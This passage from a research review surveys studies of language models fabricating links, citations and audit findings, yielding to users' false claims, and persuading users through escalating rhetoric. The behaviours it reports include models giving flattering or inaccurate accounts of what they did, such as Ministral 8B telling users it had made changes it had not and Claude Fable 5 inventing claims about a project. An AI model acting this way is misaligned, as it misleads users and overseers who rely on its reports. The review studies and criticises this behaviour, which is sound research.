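Links can fail for reasons other than fabrication, but Varga calls all 946 of these failures fabrications. Of these, 478 were "page not found" errors, which also occur when a page has moved or closed. Another 298 links didn't connect at all, 155 led to servers that refused or rejected the request, and 15 produced server errors. Counting only the "page not found" errors would halve the overall rate, from 46% to 23%. Varga doesn't break these errors down by type of company, so the gap between well-known and obscure companies could be larger or smaller under the stricter count.

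The results also apply mainly to Claude, which supplied 1,881 of the sources. GPT-4o gave a link in only 30% of its answers about well-known companies and 14% of its answers about obscure ones.

The gap fits the idea that recognising a name can suppress a model's default of declining to answer. But Varga also found that, after allowing for the two groups, links about companies with an English Wikipedia article were less likely to fail, which complicates that explanation. Both results would fit the prediction about half-known names, though links that fail for unrelated reasons could produce the same pattern.

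The regulatory comparison is weaker because answers about fines often pointed to government websites, which may block automated requests more than other sites do. Invention probably explains some of the failures, since 248 of the "page not found" errors involved the sites of Hungarian authorities and courts. But questions about security and data-protection audits sound just as official, and their failure rate was only 26.0%, so the difference may depend on which documents the user asks for. Varga also predicts that repeatedly rejecting a model's answers will make it fabricate more, but the study asked each question only once.

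### Documents a model may not have read

The researchers who studied references checked whether a source existed, not whether it supported the claim attached to it. Topaz and colleagues left that judgement to future work because it needs an expert reader. So a model can score perfectly on their test by citing real papers that have nothing to do with the passage.

Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, made invented contents easier to check by planting errors in real papers. Each altered paper had a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "robust" changed to "fragile") and an absurd phrase. In many papers, "supply chain" became "dolphin choir". They then gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro web links to the papers and asked it to find the errors.

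| Papers per request | Papers in total | Planted errors | Errors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 8 | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the last condition, the model reported no difficulty and returned a complete table of findings, including phrases such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", which appeared in none of the papers. For every invented finding, it gave a page number, the supposed original wording and an explanation. The inventions copied the style of the planted errors, so the model could imitate the form of an answer even where it hadn't found one.

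The researchers can't tell whether the model read the papers and lost track of them, or failed to open the links and wrote its findings without seeing the text. For one paper that contained the planted phrase "volcano dance", the model reported "disco dance", which suggests that it had seen part of that paper. The conditions were supposed to differ only in the number of papers, but more papers also meant more links to open. The researchers ran each condition once, on one model. The sharp fall from seven papers to eight also makes it doubtful that the amount of text alone was responsible.

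A cleaner experiment would include the full text in half of the prompts, omit it from the rest, and count how often the model described the missing text anyway. This would distinguish misreading a text from failing to say that it was missing.

Errors that a model reports can be real even if nobody planted them. Gemini reported six errors in a single paper on supply chains, none of them planted. The researchers didn't check whether the original paper contained them, but they cite a study by Lovering and colleagues in which reviewers judged that most of the unplanted errors models reported were genuine mistakes in the source papers. The phrases about squirrels and toasters are better evidence of fabrication, because a text search can confirm that they don't appear in the text.

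### Invented references in published papers

Topaz also led an audit of biomedical papers for *The Lancet*, which appeared in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, the team checked 97.1 million references and flagged 4,046 as fabricated. The rate was about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, began to climb in mid-2024, and reached 56.9 in early 2026. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

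In October 2026 the same team published an audit of science, engineering and computing papers in *PNAS*. *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (Business News This Week, 2026) reports that two experts reviewed 400 of the flagged references and confirmed 85.8% of them. Twenty-seven papers, each with at least five fabricated references, accounted for more than a third of the total.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method instead in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They measured the share of references whose titles they couldn't find, then subtracted the share from before chatbots came into wide use, which reflects ordinary mistakes and gaps in the databases. The difference is their estimate of the share that language models invented. The table compares these three audits with Xu and colleagues' audit of AI and security conferences.

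| Audit | Papers | References | Fabricated or invalid | Most recent rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Lancet* | 2.47 million | 97.1 million | 4,046 in 2,810 papers | 1 paper in 277 (early 2026) |
| *PNAS* | 500,000 | 21.6 million | 1,135 in 619 papers | 1 paper in 435 (early 2026) |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 | 2.2 million | 739 in 604 papers | 1 paper in 62 (2025) |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | 2.5 million | 111 million | about 146,932 in 2025 (estimate) | 0.21% to 1.91% of references (August 2025) |

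All four audits found an increase, but their estimates of its size differ greatly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated that by August 2025 language models had invented 0.27% of the references in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers. The *Lancet* audit used the same archive, but its figures for late 2025 work out at about 0.013%, about a twentieth of that estimate.

Much of the gap probably comes from the references that the *Lancet* team left out. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) explains that the team checked only references with a PubMed number and excluded the other 23%. A non-existent paper has no PubMed number, so the audit could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's number. The *PNAS* audit was similarly limited to references with a DOI.

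The statistical estimate could be too high or too low, because it includes anything else that made titles harder to find after 2022 but misses real papers cited with invented authors. The annual total also assumes that the trend up to August 2025 continued for the rest of the year. Automated flags need checking too. In Xu and colleagues' study, 16 people spent about a month checking 2,530 suspicious references by hand and confirmed only 739 as invalid.

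Peer review doesn't seem to remove many of the fabrications. Zhao, Wang and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the estimated fabrications remained. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly. That may be changing, since Deutschlandfunk Nova, a German radio station, reports that many publishers now use software to detect fake references.

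Fabricated citations have also reached the courts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from April 2026 in which a leading law firm blamed AI for errors in a court filing. They expect such errors to be more common and harder to detect in legal filings than in science. That isn't obvious, because opposing lawyers, unlike most readers of a scientific paper, have a reason to look up every citation. But a count of known court cases would include only the fabrications that somebody noticed, so it would depend on how often people catch them as well as how often models produce them.

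### Why audits can't identify the cause

The timing suggests that language models caused most of the increase in fabricated references in the scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also found more of these references in fields where more of the writing showed signs of AI use (a correlation of 0.44). But Topaz told Lin that the *Lancet* audit established only that the problem exists, not what caused it. Paper mills, which produce fraudulent papers for sale, and changes in how journals index papers may also have contributed.

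Even if every fabricated reference came from a language model, an audit couldn't show how often models fabricate. The rate in print depends on three quantities:

share of references invented = (share that authors take from models) × (share of those that are invented) × (share of inventions that authors miss)

Invented references can become more common in print even as models become much more reliable, if authors use models more. Suppose authors take 2% of their references from models, 40% of these are invented, and authors miss a quarter of the invented ones. Then 0.2% of published references are invented. If authors later take 10% of their references from models, only 16% of these are invented, and authors still miss a quarter of the invented ones, the rate doubles to 0.4%.

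The prompt is usually missing from the record too, so we can't tell whether an author asked for eight recent papers, support for a claim already written, or only help with the wording. A retracted *PNAS* commentary is a rare case where the request is known. The Chinese article *谁的锅？* (Li and Mei, 2026) reports that the commentary's authors gave Microsoft's Copilot a list of PubMed numbers and asked it to turn them into formatted references. Most of the references matched no paper in public databases. The authors had apparently chosen real papers, and the fabrication came in when Copilot converted the numbers. Without a lookup, this seemingly clerical step required the model to recall which paper belonged to each number.

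Experiments with a single request solve part of this problem, because the researchers write the prompt and know which model answers it. But these experiments still can't isolate the effect of post-training, because they compare finished assistants that also differ in size, training text and age. Researchers could isolate it by giving the same requests to copies of Tülu 3 from successive training stages. The requests would have to be written so that a base model could complete them, for instance as an unfinished reference list.

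## What models do when a user disputes their answer

A reader who doubts a reference can look it up, but asking the model whether it is sure is quicker. The model might recheck the question, document or calculation and correct the answer if it was wrong. It might instead defend the answer more forcefully without new evidence, or give in just because the user objected.

The wording of one reply rarely shows which of these happened, since a model could firmly restate its answer after a successful check or without checking at all. Researchers therefore have to know whether the first answer was right and control what the user says. They also need users to object to both right and wrong answers, because a model that actually checks should change the wrong ones more often. For comparison, they need cases where the user only asks the model to check again, since answers sometimes change on a second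 attempt without any pressure.

Models sometimes show in their reply how they checked a user's answer. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, found that models that resisted a wrong answer to an easy problem often quoted the clue the answer contradicted, or put the user's numbers back into the equations. A reader can repeat these checks, but has nothing to repeat when a model only says that it has carefully reviewed its work.

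### Persuasion bombing

The best-known evidence of escalation comes from Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues, who studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports that the consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Many of their messages asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions. The researchers logged every exchange and categorised the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

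They describe an escalation in three steps. GPT-4 first added statistics and other information in support of its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of its effort and transparency, but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it drew on a wider mix of tactics. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing" and sorted the tactics by Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

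| Appeal | What GPT-4 did |
| --- | --- |
| Credibility (ethos) | Apologised for errors but treated them as minor, displayed its calculations, or blamed the user for missing data |
| Logic (logos) | Added comparisons and precise figures, and reframed the analysis to support the same conclusion |
| Emotion (pathos) | Mirrored the user's language, affirmed the user's points, and wrote of what "we" were doing |

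MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 flooded users with data and analyses they had not requested.

Accounts of the study give different numbers. Walsh reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, and Skills4Good AI, in *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, both report 244 consultants, and Skills4Good AI also reports 132 attempts at validation. These figures are compatible if 244 consultants took part and 72 of them tried to validate GPT-4's output, 132 times in all. The 4,339 prompts would then come either from all 244 consultants (about 18 each) or, as Walsh's wording suggests, from the 72 (about 60 each). This is an inference from how the accounts use the numbers. If it is right, about 70% of the consultants never challenged the model, and the findings describe the minority who did.

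Skills4Good AI also claims that pushback led to escalation in all 132 attempts. This may reflect how the responses were coded as much as how GPT-4 behaved. The categories include apologies, calculations, figures and agreement, so almost any answer to a request for justification would count as persuasion. If a consultant asked "Why this brand?", a human analyst with a correct recommendation would also show calculations and add data.

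Distinguishing escalation from a justified defence requires evidence that GPT-4's recommendation was wrong or that its extra figures had no basis. Walsh writes that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong. The commentator Stephen Downes doubts that the task has a correct answer and says a business student might defend an analysis the same way. He also objects that the 2026 study used OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023.

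Lifshitz attributes the behaviour to systems designed for "adoption and stickiness". The study can't test this explanation because it did not compare GPT-4 with its base model. A base model continuing a transcript in which one speaker had argued for a brand might well keep arguing for it too. Two studies from October 2026 challenged much newer models, but they counted changed answers, not persuasive tactics, so they do not repeat the consultants' experiment.

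### Confidence in debates

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) measured how models' stated confidence changes when they meet opposition. Ten models debated six policy motions, with an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech from each side. After each speech, both sides privately bet between 0 and 100 on their chance of winning.

In the main set-up, different models faced each other. In the other three, each model faced a copy of itself, and the researchers told it that its opponent was equally capable. In one of these, they also told it that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another, they showed both sides the bets.

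| Set-up | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Final bet | Debates where both sides ended above 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the chance was 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, bets public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Every debate has one winner and one loser, so calibrated bets would average 50%. All four averages ended above that. Prasad and Nguyen also call it mathematically impossible for both sides to be above 75%. That is too strong, because each model bet after seeing its own latest speech but not its opponent's. Two calibrated debaters could occasionally both have reason to bet high, though not on average.

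Models that were told their chance was even made first bets averaging 50.0%, which may only repeat the number in the prompt, but their average then rose to 57.1%. Most of that rise came between the first and second bets. Some of it may come from models that started too low, since Gemini 2.0 Flash's first bets averaged 36% and Qwen-Max's 43%. A rise to 50% by those two alone would account for 2 of the 7 points.

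The debate role probably explains some of the overconfidence. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which human college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average. A model in a debate has to write speeches that favour one side, and those speeches then form half of the transcript on which it bases its next bet. But every model that placed bets was arguing a side, so the bets alone aren't enough to measure how much of the rise in confidence comes from the role. An assistant that has just recommended a clothing brand is in a similar position, because it has already argued for one answer in its earlier replies.

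In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026), two reasoning models of 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered first and the other looked for flaws in its reasoning. If they disagreed, they exchanged arguments for up to two more rounds, and either was free to change its answer.

These debates corrected far more wrong answers than they introduced. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek's from 78.0% to 87.5%. In 577 cases, the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. A critique that points to a specific flaw gives the other model something to check, unlike a vague objection such as "That doesn't sound right."

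Confidence was less responsive to disagreement. A model that defended its answer against criticism did not become less confident, and a model that changed its answer often became more confident in the new one. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. If their errors were independent, Qwen3 would be right about 60% of the time and DeepSeek about 40%, so both should become much less sure until they have examined the critique. The confidence levels themselves mean little, because Vamosi had instructed the first speaker to be confident.

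### Calibration after a user's objection

In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to calibration when a user objects, rather than another model as in a debate. They asked a model a factual question, then sent a message that tried to persuade it to change its answer. They measured confidence as token confidence averaged over the answer, as in *The Alignment Paradox*. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the first and second answers on three sets of questions.

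| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 → 0.264 | 0.073 → 0.216 | 0.241 → 0.350 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.241 → 0.334 | 0.121 → 0.242 | 0.341 → 0.495 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.102 → 0.155 | 0.150 → 0.211 | 0.224 → 0.262 |

(For Llama on NQ, the paper's text gives an increase of 0.103, slightly less than the 0.109 in its table.)

Calibration worsened in all nine comparisons, but this doesn't prove that the models became more confident on average. Expected calibration error (ECE) also rises when accuracy falls and confidence stays the same, and Llama changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. Still, in 23.7% of the conversations in which Llama's confidence rose, it went from a right answer to a wrong one.

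A model can therefore give in to the user and sound more confident than before. Copying may be part of the reason, because language models often give a high probability to words already in their context, including an answer the user has named. The study can't separate this effect from that of persuasion, since it had no condition in which the user mentioned the wrong answer without arguing for it. All three models are also small and old by current standards.

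### Early tests of yielding

Sharma and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) set the pattern for most later tests of whether models yield to users. Liu, Akalin and colleagues' *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) recounts one of its examples, in which an assistant might call an argument strong if the user liked it and unconvincing if the user didn't. Yang and colleagues credit Sharma and colleagues with tracing this behaviour to human preference data, in which people favour agreement.

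*TRUTH DECAY* extended these tests from one objection to as many as seven. It put multiple-choice questions to Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, then sent follow-ups that criticised the answer, asked "Are you sure?", cited other people's opinions or asserted a different answer as fact. On MMLU-Pro, a test of professional and academic knowledge, Llama's accuracy was between 29% and 34% after one follow-up, depending on the type. After three it was 6% to 12%, and after seven it was 4% to 9%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 49.3% to 26.8% on the same test, and Claude Haiku fell from 76.7% to 30.2% when users criticised its answers. (The paper calls some of these figures "sycophancy", but they are accuracies.)

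MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so random guessing would score about 10%. By the seventh follow-up, Llama scored below that, which suggests the messages led it away from the right answers and didn't just make its answers erratic.

When Claude Haiku's first answer was right, the model changed it about 10% of the time at each follow-up, but when its first answer was wrong, the rate climbed to 50% by the fourth. Liu and colleagues infer that the model was less confident in its wrong answers, although they didn't measure its confidence directly. None of the follow-ups included an argument for the right answer, so the study can't show whether these models would have accepted a valid correction more readily than a false one.

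### When the user's claim is hard to check

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested eight current models on 200 questions. The user first asked each question without giving an opinion, then pressed for a particular answer in three more messages. When a question had a known answer, the user pressed for a wrong one. Two language models graded 103,939 replies. Three people labelled 120 replies on which the graders agreed, and their majority label matched the graders' label on 118.

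The table shows how often a model with reasoning switched off had adopted the user's answer by the last turn. It leaves out conversations in which the model favoured that answer before the user pressed for it.

| Question | What checking the user's claim requires | Adopted the user's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General and clinical facts | Recalling one fact | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzle, shallow | One clue | 6.4% |
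| Logic puzzle, deep | Combining 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Unknowable quantity | Impossible | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | Impossible | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | Impossible | 77.0% |

The puzzles provide the best evidence about checking. Each gives clues about several people and asks, for example, which pet the Dane owns. If the user insists it's the dog, the difficulty of checking is the fewest clues that together rule that out, which a program calculated for each puzzle. The researchers also asked two questions about the same puzzle, one that took few clues to check and one that took more, so the models read the same clues for both. All eight models gave in more often on the question that was harder to check, by 7 to 43 percentage points. When refuting the user took 12 or 16 clues, the models gave in 48.0% of the time.

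Most of these models yielded mainly on puzzles they couldn't solve. Yang and colleagues estimated whether a model could solve a puzzle from its first answers in the other conversations about that puzzle. Models yielded in 3.5% of conversations about deep puzzles they could reliably solve, and in 35.5% of conversations about deep puzzles they couldn't. Claude Sonnet 5 yielded in 1 of 80 and 13 of 24, respectively. Agreeing with a confident user is less clearly a fault when the model has no answer of its own, but the honest reply would be that it can't verify either answer.

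At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two models tested with reasoning, solved nearly all the deep puzzles and never adopted a wrong answer. Without reasoning, they adopted wrong answers at rates of 19.2% and 12.5%, respectively. Claude's improvement is partly an artefact, because it ran out of tokens on some of the largest problems and those replies are missing. On conversations that Claude completed both with and without reasoning, the rate fell by 7.8 percentage points.

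However, reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, so the questions about unknowable quantities are closer to the case of the Bronze Age wells. In these questions, the user pressed the model for an exact value of something that nobody has measured or that doesn't exist. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B never gave one, but Gemini 3 Flash asserted the user's number in 35.6% of conversations. In those conversations, yielding to the user also meant fabricating, because the user had made up the number.

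Models also differed widely on contested policies, where Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's position 0.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 51.4%. The high rate for personal choices is harder to interpret, because there is no correct answer for the model to abandon, and a friend who has heard what someone wants to do may reasonably support it.

The form of the pressure made little difference. Models adopted the user's answer 15.0% of the time after plain repetition, compared with 12.9% when the user added a fallacy, such as an appeal to popularity, and 13.2% when the user added emotion. Of the answers adopted by the final turn, 84.0% first appeared after the first push. Only models that had resisted the first push could concede for the first time after a later one, so this figure doesn't show that a second push is harmless to a model that is close to conceding. Some models conceded but later dropped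 the user's answer, so counting concessions at any point in the conversation, not just at the end, raises the overall rate from 13.2% to 16.5%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the task explains far more of the variation than the model does. This result depends partly on their choice of tasks, which ranged from basic facts to decisions about someone's own life. If the benchmark had included only hard puzzles, the model would have explained more of the variation.

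### When the user is right

A model that never changes its answer would look perfect in a test where the user is always wrong. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, avoided this problem by having users object to both right and wrong answers. They selected questions that a model answered consistently, then had the user push for a wrong answer when the model was right and for the right answer when it was wrong, using the same wording in both cases.

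They summarised the results with two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. H is the share of conversations in which the model concedes to a user who is right, and F the share in which it concedes to a user who is wrong. With z as the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

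A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes better between good and bad corrections, and a lower c means that it concedes more readily to both. Three invented models show why a single concession rate is not enough:

| Model | Concedes to right users | Concedes to wrong users | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| B | 98% | 65% | 1.67 | −1.22 |
| C | 80% | 70% | 0.32 | −0.68 |

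Models A and B distinguish valid corrections from false ones almost equally well, although B gives up right answers three times as often. Model C accepts as many valid corrections as A but hardly distinguishes them from false ones.

The real models varied a great deal:

| Model | Concedes to wrong users | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | at most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | 53% to 81% | below 0.9 |
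| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% | too close to the ceiling to estimate |

When the user was right, every model except the two GPT-6 models adopted the correct answer at least 79% of the time under every kind of pressure. The GPT-6 models fell below 79% under at least one kind, so their resistance to pressure also led them to reject some valid corrections. Of these results, this is the closest to GPT-4's refusal to back down with the consultants. But a model that keeps a wrong answer may restate it briefly or even with a hedge, so this result doesn't show that the models escalated.

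These rates are much higher than the 1.3% that Yang and colleagues found for facts. The models were different and the questions were harder, including graduate-level science and competition mathematics. The wording may matter too. In most of Basta and colleagues' conversations, the user ended with "Please change your answer to" followed by the answer they proposed, so a model may have changed its answer to follow an instruction rather than because it accepted the claim.

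Five of the seven models conceded more readily when the user cited a textbook, without saying what was in it, than when the user simply disagreed. Four also became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones could have done better at this. Forceful wording had little effect on most models, but it made both GPT-6 models less likely to concede.

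Comparing how often a model concedes to right and wrong users doesn't establish that it recognises valid corrections. The questions it consistently gets wrong are probably harder for it than those it gets right, so it might concede more often to right users because it was less sure of its wrong answers.

The researchers also asked models whether the user's message had changed their answer, and most acknowledged that it had. But Ministral 8B denied it in 30.5% of cases where it had dropped a right answer after the user appealed to their own word or authority. Any error it then claimed to have found in its reasoning would be invented, since the original answer was correct. The percentage is rough because human coders agreed only moderately about these explanations. Still, a model's account of why it changed its mind is poor evidence that it checked anything.

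In a second experiment, the same models worked as customer-support agents. Users pressed them to change the email address on an account, which the rules allowed only after the system had confirmed the user's identity. DeepSeek and Llama, which had readily abandoned correct answers, never made the change without confirmation. In this experiment, the models had an explicit rule and a status message to check. Ministral 8B told 20.0% of verified users that it had made a change when it had not.

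### An admission from Claude Fable 5

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a case in which a user's challenge did expose fabrication. On 3 September 2026, Sánchez was using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to help prepare the paper. The model presented accurate tables from the project's result files, but misdescribed the purpose of a script, wrongly claimed that the paper had no test of questions requiring many steps, and based a critique on a set of tested models that it had not verified. It stated the false claims as confidently as the true figures.

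Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and challenged them, but didn't trust Fable 5's assurances and checked the source documents. The model then replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine."

This is an anecdote about one session that Sánchez chose to report, so it does not show how often Fable 5 behaves this way. The admission is also weak evidence by itself, because a model that yields when challenged might have confessed just as readily to inventing something true. Sánchez established the fabrication by checking the files, which the model should have done before describing the project.

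### How one kind of training could produce both responses

Preference training rewards whichever reply an evaluator likes better, and that can depend on the form of the user's objection. The same training could therefore lead a model to escalate in some disputes and yield in others.

Suppose an evaluator approves of a concession if they think the user's objection is right, and otherwise approves of a well-argued defence. Training then favours conceding when the probability that they think the objection is right is above 0.5, and defending when it is below. That probability is likely to be high when a user says "No, it's the other brand", because the user already holds a rival view. It is likely to be low when a user asks "How did you reach that conclusion?", since they may only want reasons, and a fuller argument then does better. Raters may also prefer confident answers whether or not they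 can check them, so training could reward an assured tone in both cases.

On this account, a model's best reply to a user whose view is unclear may be to express agreement while keeping its original answer. GPT-4 sometimes did this with the consultants: it apologised and affirmed their assessment but did not change its recommendation. Researchers could disagree about whether to count such a reply as sycophantic or persuasive.

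The same reasoning suggests that the model, which cannot check the paper on Bronze Age wells, may defend its summary with an invented quotation if the user says only that the summary doesn't sound right. It may instead apologise and agree if the user says that the village was abandoned after a fire.

Some evidence suggests that models are more likely to abandon a right answer when the user names a different one. Llama 3.3 70B changed a right answer in 4% of conversations when a user only asked it to double-check, compared with at least 96% when the user pushed for a specific answer. But the user doesn't always need to name an answer. In *TRUTH DECAY*, asking "Are you sure?" reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy about as much as asserting a different answer did. Basta and colleagues also cite an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which the same question led ten models to abandon right answers.

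How easily the model can check the claim seems to matter more. Current models mostly keep an answer when one remembered fact or one clue is enough to refute the user. They give in more often when the check is long and the user offers another answer. Models probably escalate only when they have no decisive check and can always produce another argument, as on the question of which clothing brand deserves investment. The second condition is a conjecture, because none of these studies compared how often models escalate on different types of question.

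The evidence that training causes yielding is stronger than the evidence that it causes escalation. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Shapira and colleagues, who found that training against a learned reward amplifies agreement whenever the reward is higher for agreeing than for correcting. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, training for warmth raised error rates most when users expressed a false belief or sadness, although that training used no preference ratings. For escalation, the BCG study tested only the finished GPT-4 and the debates used only finished assistants, so neither isolates the effect of training. Liu and colleagues suggest that models anchor on their own earlier replies and favour coherence over truth. If so, a base model might defend a position it had already taken in a transcript, even without helpfulness training.

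## What happens when a user keeps asking for more detail

A user can push a model beyond the information it has without disagreeing with it. Someone who believes the summary of the Bronze Age wells paper may ask how many wells there were, how deep they were and how the archaeologists dated them. These questions don't suggest a different answer for the model to adopt, so it can reply only with a fact, an admission of ignorance or an invention.

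### How an early error grows

At every turn, the model receives the whole conversation so far, including its own replies, and predicts what comes next. Its fourth reply depends on

P(reply 4 | question 1, reply 1, question 2, reply 2, question 3, reply 3, question 4)

When the user asks for more detail, the model's input includes its first reply, but nothing marks that reply as a guess. In the text that models learn from, later sentences mostly agree with earlier ones, so the model is more likely to write replies that agree with what it has already written. If the model's first reply gave a falling water table as the cause, for example, it becomes more likely to say that later wells were deeper. Preference training may strengthen this tendency, because a rater who can't check the facts can still notice a contradiction.

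Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave the process its name. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any senator from a given US state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before writing any working. GPT-3.5 got 39.9% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 16.6%, and after a wrong answer they always went on to justify it. GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677. (The product is actually 9,685.)

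The researchers then asked the same model about its false claims in a new conversation, for example whether 13 was a factor of 9,677. GPT-4 identified 87% of its false claims as false, and GPT-3.5 identified 67%. So the models could reject most of these claims when asked about them separately, but produced them when justifying a wrong answer.

The low scores partly reflect the test design. Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that tended to start with the wrong word would fail almost the whole set. When the researchers told the models to think step by step, the errors on senators disappeared, and the error rates fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Reasoning models now work this way by default, so answering too early probably matters less than it did in 2023. But an answer from an earlier turn stays in the conversation no matter how long the model reasons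 before its next reply.

The wells example also differs from these questions because a model can't check how many wells a paper describes, whereas it can check whether 13 divides 9,677. Asking about the fourteen wells in a new conversation might produce a different number, but that number would be right only by luck.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing within single long answers from open models, using a language model with web search to check each claim. In the Qwen3 family, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was unsupported too. The ratio of the two risks grew from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the model with 8 billion parameters. Answers also got worse as they went on:

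| Model | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative increase by the end | Approximate rate at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The largest model here has the lowest error rate at both the start and the end of the answer, although Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable. The relative decline from start to end does grow with model size.

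Neighbouring claims may also be wrong together because they concern the same obscure subject. Chakrabarti compared claims only within answers that contained both supported and unsupported ones, but some parts of an answer can still be harder than others. He also intervened where a model's token probabilities diverged sharply from those of a stronger model. When he reduced the spread of the disagreement, unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. This is better evidence that later errors are avoidable, but because the stronger model was guiding the text after the first error, it doesn't show what would have happened if only the first claim had been changed to a true one.

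*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives three possible reasons why longer answers contain more errors. Early errors may lead to later ones, consistency may be harder to maintain over a long context, or the model may run out of facts it can state reliably and move on to less reliable ones. The third reason matters most when a user keeps asking for detail, because it doesn't require an early error. A model could describe a paper's main argument correctly and start inventing details only when the user asks for the sample size.

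### Rates over three turns

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors increase over a conversation. It used 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions based on the tested model's replies. Each question included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

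An automated judge then looked up the sources. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source didn't exist as cited or didn't fully support the claim. In programming, it counted a whole reply as hallucinated if any package, import or function call in it was invented. The table gives the percentage rates averaged over the three turns, first without web search and then with it.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning |
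| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal cases | 44.8 → 33.0 | 33.5 → 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 → 29.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 → 29.2 | 74.0 → 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 → 29.0 | 32.2 → 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 → 30.2 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

These rates are high partly because the standard is strict. A true claim attached to the wrong paper counts as a hallucination, and so does a claim that its source supports only in part. On research questions, search cut faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5, but 29.5% of its claims still went beyond what the cited source said, as did 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues note that models often couldn't open the PDFs that their searches found, so a model could have had a real paper's title and web address without its contents.

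In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose in later turns. The researchers attribute this to models building on their own mistakes. For research questions, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn came back later, so repetition by itself probably explains only a small part of the rise. A later reply could also build on a false claim without citing the same source again.

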